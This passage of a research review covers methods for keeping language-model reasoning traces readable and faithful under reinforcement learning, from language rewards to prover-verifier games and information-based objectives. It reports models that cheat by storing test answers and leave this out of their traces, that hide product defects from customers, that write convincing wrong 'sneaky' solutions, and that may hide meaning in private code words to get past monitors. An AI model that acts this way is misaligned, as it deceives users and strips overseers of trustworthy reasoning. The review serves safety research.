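*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, an August 2026 study by Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos, describes this work as repairing the loss of language without reducing accuracy, which is roughly true in comparison with the starting model. Compared with answer-only training, though, the strict penalty lowered accuracy by 18 points, and the full method was still 7 points behind after an extra round of training. On English questions, where the model had no need to change language, answer-only training and one round of the full method scored almost the same (55.4% and 55.0%). The lower accuracy therefore seems to come from giving up a stronger language, not from keeping the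 reasoning readable.

Other experiments also found lower accuracy. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that a reward for matching the prompt's language, when trained on several languages, also worked in languages not included in training. But models rewarded for reasoning in English were still 6.6 points more accurate. The researchers applied the matching reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were already in the desired language, since training can't reinforce what a model never writes.

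The same principle offers a way to protect a language without grading the trace at all. If the model never tries English, English can't win. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested this on the Llama model that had abandoned Ukrainian:

| Change to training | Ukrainian words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 70.9% |
| Lower temperature (0.8 instead of 1) | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| No sampling from the least likely fifth of word choices | 81.9% | 64.2% |
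| Korean problems added | 0.0% | 72.1% |
| Korean, Chinese and English problems added | 79.6% | 63.5% |

The three sampling changes that preserved Ukrainian each reduced the model's 17-point accuracy gain from training by 5 to 7 points. A language reward also preserved Ukrainian and reduced accuracy less. But limiting what a model tries also limits the useful methods it can discover.

### Greek traces that survived

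Kirouane and Petrocheilos started with models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. They counted a reasoning trace as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. When asked questions in Greek, the base model they examined most closely wrote none of 1,000 traces in Greek. After fine-tuning on matched Greek and English examples, four models reasoned in Greek on 97.4% to 98.1% of Greek questions. They still reasoned in English when the question was in English.

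The effect on accuracy is unclear. The fine-tuned Alibaba model scored 73.7% on the Greek tests, and its base scored 80.6%. But when the researchers trained a model three times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, the scores ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%. Greek also takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models, so a token limit or a per-token penalty would put more pressure on Greek traces than on English ones.

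Imitation can also make a habit too rigid. An earlier version, trained only to reason in Greek, ignored an explicit request to reason in English on all 1,000 Greek questions. With matched examples, the Alibaba model obeyed 44.8% of the time, but the two NVIDIA models still never did.

The researchers then gave the fine-tuned Alibaba model reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, using 2,000 problems and eight attempts at each.

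| Reward | Traces in Greek |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98% |
| Random | 98.06% |
| Right answer, requested format and finishing in time | 98.22% |
| The same, plus a language reward | 98.02% |

The model's use of Greek did not decline without a reward for it, and adding the language reward made no measurable difference. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, by contrast, use of the right language fell to zero. The theory of selection suggests two reasons for the difference. Switching to English offered little benefit, because the language of the trace changed accuracy by only 1.4 points in a controlled comparison on the same questions, well within the noise. The model also began with nearly all its traces in Greek, so training had few English attempts to reinforce. The smaller model began with about a quarter of its responses in the right language and could gain a great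 deal from English.

This is one of the closest tests yet of whether a feature of written reasoning decays when training stops rewarding it. It used one model, one seed and a short run. The format reward also required the trace to contain some working, so the training wasn't quite outcome-only.

### Traces that pass to the next model

Developers often train new models on text from older ones. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how companies can save successful answers or traces from one model's reinforcement learning and add them to a later model's pretraining data, or to the examples it imitates before its own reinforcement learning. The later model can then inherit a clear style, as may have happened with Claude, or an odd vocabulary, as may have happened between o3 and GPT-5.

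Filtering those traces resembles purifying selection, because it removes bad variants before they can reproduce. Suppose that in each generation of models, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a garbled trace by five, and a filter then removes nine out of ten garbled traces. The odds halve each generation, so garbling dies out even though reinforcement learning favours it. A subtler change, such as using "scoreboard" for a grader, might pass the filter every time. If its odds also grow five-fold per generation, it will spread from 0.1% of traces to about 11% in three generations.

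Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student despite a filter that targets them. Forethought cites experiments in which a student picked up a teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a student learned a teacher's preference even though the filtering model was looking for it. These experiments concerned goals and attitudes, not legibility. Forethought expects that when a behaviour is narrow and easy to notice, developers can overcome inheritance fairly easily by training on examples of the opposite. That description fits mixed languages and gibberish but not private meanings for ordinary words.

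A filter can also remove information that a reader needs. If it discards traces in which a model admits to cheating, later models may learn to leave out the admission, just as they might when a grader accidentally sees their traces.

### Ordinary words without the computation

All these methods act on the text, and the same text can accompany different computations. Suppose a model learns to work out 17 × 24 internally, so its answer no longer depends on the steps it writes, but it still writes "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408". The trace matches the readable examples, earns the full language reward and passes any filter for style or correctness. A KL penalty is zero if the reference model gives those words the same probability.

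Text that contains no reasoning can still satisfy a language reward. The futoshiki model's entire trace, "reasoning process here", would get a perfect score from DeepSeek's formula because all three words are English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the same weakness in a draft of their own reward before they trained with it: fluent Greek with no calculation earned a full score. They then required traces to include an intermediate value other than the answer, but a model could include such a value without using it. They acknowledge that they assumed their traces were faithful and did not test whether they were.

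Imitation can even teach a model to write reasoning that it doesn't use to reach its answer. For some of R1's examples on everyday requests, DeepSeek had an older model write the traces in short paragraphs and a natural, conversational tone, and human annotators checked them for accuracy. Such text can be clear and correct without recording how any network reached its answer. Yu and colleagues' worked solutions were also written for a reader, but the written steps helped the model solve their puzzles, so outcome-only training made it depend on those steps more. On a task that the model can already do without writing, the same kind of examples could keep it writing what looks like reasoning long after the text had stopped contributing to its answers.

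## Can training reward reasoning for informing a reader?

Language rewards and KL penalties can preserve familiar words without making them informative. Developers can instead give the trace a function by training the model to write reasoning that someone else can use, or by making its answer depend on that reasoning. This would be like returning a population to an environment where a declining trait is useful. Researchers have tried several versions of this training, and measured accuracy losses range from zero to about 35 percentage points.

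### Writing for a weaker checker

OpenAI made an early attempt before it released any reasoning models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. At first they rewarded only right answers, with a small KL penalty. The model's solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

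In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution was correct. They took longer to judge solutions the model wrote after training than those it wrote before, and they made nearly twice as many errors. Both differences were larger on problems the model could not reliably solve.

Unlike Sullivan and Koller's experiment, this one compares a model's writing with its own earlier writing, so it is direct evidence that legibility can fall under outcome-only reward. But it doesn't isolate neglect as the cause. Solving a problem several ways may have raised accuracy, in which case training selected for longer solutions. A strict time limit also makes any long solution harder to check, however clear it is.

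To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues had the model, which they call the prover, write for a smaller model, the verifier. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier studied right and wrong solutions and learned to predict which were correct.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

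The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, then joined the verifier's training examples, and both models started the next round from their original weights. A trick that had worked on the verifier once was therefore less likely to work again.

The most effective reward compared each solution's score from the verifier with the average for that problem. For example:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
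|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |

Training penalizes a helpful prover more for a right answer with an unconvincing solution than for a wrong answer with a convincing one, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. A version that put correctness first trained less well.

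By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate than at the start. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% when only correctness is rewarded.

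The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The method worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen settings caused these failures, but the last result makes sense, since a prover has little reason to spell things out for a verifier as capable as itself.

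They also warned that putting pressure on a model's reasoning could limit its performance and encourage it to hide its intentions. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system from small models. Their solver, trained only for right answers, scored 57.0% on school mathematics, and 56.9% after a translator rewrote its solutions for a verifier. Their version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

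Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, as translations did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than showing what produced the answer. The translator could replace a lucky guess with a sound proof, and the reader would learn that the answer was right but not how the solver found it.

### Rewarding traces that matter

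Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer need not reduce accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues rewarded the model for its answer and also for either the trace's sufficiency (whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone) or its causal importance (how much the model's answer depends on the trace).

reward = score for the answer + weight × sufficiency (or causal importance)

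A weight of 1 on the sufficiency reward worked best. Since sufficiency is either 0 or 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace then earned as much as a right answer with an insufficient one. Even so, final accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only reward. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other, and the traces contained more of the intermediate steps the task required. Unlike the imitation method, this method needed no worked solutions from a stronger model. But it didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do at the start, because the added reward gives no information about how to solve them.

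A trace can score well on sufficiency just by restating the question. For example, a trace that says only "I need to multiply 17 by 24" would score 1, because the reader can do the multiplication. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the trained traces with a stricter test that first deletes any restatement of the question, and still found an improvement.

A model could raise causal importance by delaying the answer instead of explaining it, because the measure is highest when nobody could predict the answer until the end of the trace. Sufficiency also rose, which suggests that delay was not the main effect here, although a similar reward in *Why2Speak* did not make reasoning more faithful.

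### Information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about what the model will do next. Their target is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and each attempt gets the score

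score = ln P(output | prompt, own trace) − ln (average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all the group's traces)

Suppose a model can either solve a programming problem properly or cheat by storing the answers to the tests. It makes four attempts, and one of them ends in a cheating program. The score of that attempt depends on the traces:

| Traces | Chance of this program after its own trace | Average over the four traces | Score |
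|---|---|---|---|
| Two plan to cheat, two plan a real solution, and this one plans to cheat | 80% | 45% | +0.58 |
| The same mixture, but this one plans a real solution | 10% | 45% | −1.50 |
| All four say only "write the function" | 45% | 45% | 0 |

The researchers divide the score by output length so that long outputs gain no advantage, then scale it, cap it and add it to the task reward. Nobody has to label the program as cheating or decide whether the trace is good.

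The formula gives no credit when every attempt leads to the same output. If all the traces for 17 × 24 make 408 equally likely, they all score zero, whether they contain clear working or none. The objective therefore has the most effect when a model might do several different things, which is also when traces are most useful to a monitor.

Information about the output may still not be the information a monitor wants. A trace could reveal a program's variable names without revealing that it cheats. If Y is the property of interest, such as whether the program cheats, then

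I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. Anwar and colleagues proved that reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), with information measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the trace carries 0.02 nats about whether the program cheats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

They tested the objective on three tasks with deliberate loopholes: programming, difficult mathematics in which any negative number counted as right, and translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, a reward that ignored the trace was enough to make a monitor's accuracy fall sharply. The model wrote what looked like genuine working, then gave an answer that used the loophole. Writing a negative number requires no working, so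 the trace was still readable but no longer helped the model reach its answer.

The information term prevented most of this, even when the model was also rewarded for satisfying a monitor. The monitor stayed accurate during training. The model stopped cheating in the programming task, never started in mathematics, and cheated less in Lean.

### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues also used the information score to repair models whose traces had already become less useful. They removed the reward for the task and instead penalised the model for changing its outputs:

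reward = information score − β × change in the output's probability

A larger β holds the outputs closer to those of the damaged model.

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Original model | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Completeness of traces (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Reward for satisfying a monitor | Monitor's accuracy | About 79% | Lower | About 79% |
| Fine-tuning on documents about a monitor | Monitor's accuracy | 97.8% | 72.8% | 100% |

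The first model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A length penalty had cut its median trace on graduate-level science questions from 886 tokens to 256 without reducing its accuracy. The penalty had removed steps, but legibility hardly changed (0.97 before, 0.96 after). Repair restored most of the steps but lengthened the median trace to 598 tokens. With a larger β, the median trace was 341 tokens, but completeness recovered only to 0.81.

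In the other two cases the models' behaviour changed along with their traces. The third model had learned from company documents to hide product defects from customers and to leave this out of its reasoning. Before the repair it denied a known defect 75.7% of the time, and afterwards it always disclosed the defect. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also have scored 100% after the repair, so that score can't show whether the new traces would reveal a deception. The second model cheated less after the repair than it had before any reinforcement learning.

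Training can make a trace more informative about the output in two ways, by making the trace describe the output or by making the output follow the trace. The second probably explains some of the changes seen after training. After training on the objective, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B carried out between 5.3% and 11.5% of harmful requests, down from 34.2%, although nothing in the reward referred to harm. Less harmful behaviour is welcome, but a developer who wanted only more informative traces would also get a model that behaves differently.

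### Sending the information through the trace

Every method so far changes the reward. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. When a model answers a question, information can go from the prompt into the trace and then into the answer, or it can go straight from the prompt to the answer. Ordinary training strengthens whichever route produced the reward. The researchers tried four ways of favouring the route through the trace:

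- **Update mask:** while the optimiser calculates an update, the answer's tokens cannot draw directly on the prompt.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can draw on the prompt as usual, but the update cannot strengthen that connection.
- **CoT gradient:** only the computation at the trace's tokens contributes directly to changes in the weights.
- **Adversarial training:** the researchers disturb the network's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so the answer cannot rely on it.

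The model's attempts and their advantages are the same as in outcome-only training, and no grader sees the trace.

In the first test, a small Gemma model did arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer from "a Stanford professor". The suggestion was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong suggestions and seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the suggestion much more often, and the CoT gradient also helped it solve more of the problems where the suggestion was wrong.

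The second task was repairing faulty code. Every version of a larger Gemma model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, often by storing those tests' answers in a table, but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. The ordinary model almost never showed the table in its trace. None of the four methods stopped the cheating, but all except the gradient mask made the model show the table much more often.

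A third test, by Jia and colleagues, bears more directly on neglect. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems without suggested answers and tested it on 1,000 new problems with wrong suggestions added. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the suggestions it followed. With the CoT gradient, about 90% of the traces in which the model followed a suggestion reflected it at least implicitly. The two models were equally accurate without suggestions and followed wrong ones about equally often.

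The training problems contained no suggestions, so the reward could not have directly favoured or penalised admitting to them. The decline in the ordinary model's faithfulness is therefore one of the better candidates for loss through neglect. It could still be a side effect of selection for something else, such as a more uniform way of writing out mathematics, and the evidence comes from a single model.

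Unlike the mutual-information objective, these methods need no extra score. But they do need access to the network's internal calculations, and the two masks took too much computing power to use in the mathematics experiment. Developers could combine the two approaches, since the mutual-information objective changes the reward and these methods change the update.

Jia and colleagues also found a reason for caution about rewarding a model for depending on its trace. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Yet blocking access to the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, so a reward based on that measure could have favoured the model that acknowledged the hint less often.

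### Can a weaker model use the trace?

Whichever method developers choose, they need a test of whether its traces help a reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* provides one. Its researchers cut traces off at many points, gave each fragment to a weaker model, and recorded how often that model went on to solve the problem:

usefulness = weaker model's accuracy, averaged over the cut-off points

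Suppose a weaker model solves 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of problems when given four increasingly long fragments of one model's reasoning traces. The average is 55%. If another model's fragments give 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, the average is 30%, although the complete traces are equally helpful. The second model's important steps come only at the end. A trace that stated the answer in its first line would also score well, so the researchers repeated the test with only the fragments that came before the answer. The ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

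On this test, which covered about 84,000 traces from 12 models, more accurate models tended to write less useful traces (a rank correlation of −0.39), as the GPT-OSS-120B result suggested. Differences in trace length did not explain this. But Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

Useful traces were also easier to check in some subjects. When the researchers planted errors in mathematics traces, a small monitor model's alarms were more often correct for models with more useful traces (a rank correlation of 0.90). On graduate-level science, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because checking those traces requires facts that a small model doesn't know and can't verify from the trace alone, however clearly it is written.

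Reward models score the quality of text, but the scores that three of them gave to correct traces were almost unrelated to the traces' usefulness. If such a model has access to traces during training, as happened by accident in some of Anthropic's training, we can't assume it will give higher scores to the ones that help a reader.

A small model may need help that a person doesn't, so the test may misjudge how useful a trace is to a person. The researchers also compared finished models, so they can't say whether reinforcement learning made the traces less useful. Applying the test to checkpoints from a single run would answer that.

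### The risk in grading what a model writes

Rewarding a trace for how it looks to a grader can teach a model to write traces that look good but mislead. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports mixed results from earlier experiments, in which some models learned to hide their reasoning while others kept it legible under similar pressure. This risk has also come up at OpenAI, where graders accidentally saw traces during some of the training of recent models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the effects.

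The methods differ in how far they expose a model to this pressure:

| Method | What judges the trace | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | A small model's opinion of the solution | Convincing but wrong solutions |
| Separate translator | Nothing judges the solver's own trace | The translation may not reflect how the solver worked |
| Reward for sufficiency | Whether another model's answer depends on seeing the question | Restating the question |
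| Reward for causal importance | The model's own answer probabilities | Delaying the answer |
| Mutual information | The model's own output probabilities | A private code |
| Information-flow training | Nothing | A private code |

The prover-verifier game is the most vulnerable to reasoning that only sounds right, because it rewards the prover for being convincing. The sneaky role exists to limit the damage. The last three methods don't reward a trace for how it sounds, so a model gains nothing by sounding innocent. But they don't require anyone else to understand the trace. If "vael" reliably led a model to copy from the answer key, the word would carry as much information about the output as a plain English sentence would. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of such hidden encoding in one of their experiments.

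They suggest calculating the information score from an outside monitor's probabilities instead of the model's own. "Vael" would then add nothing to the score unless the monitor could interpret it. The monitor would only have to predict the output, not approve of it, so a plain statement that the model was about to cheat would still score well. They leave this version for future work.
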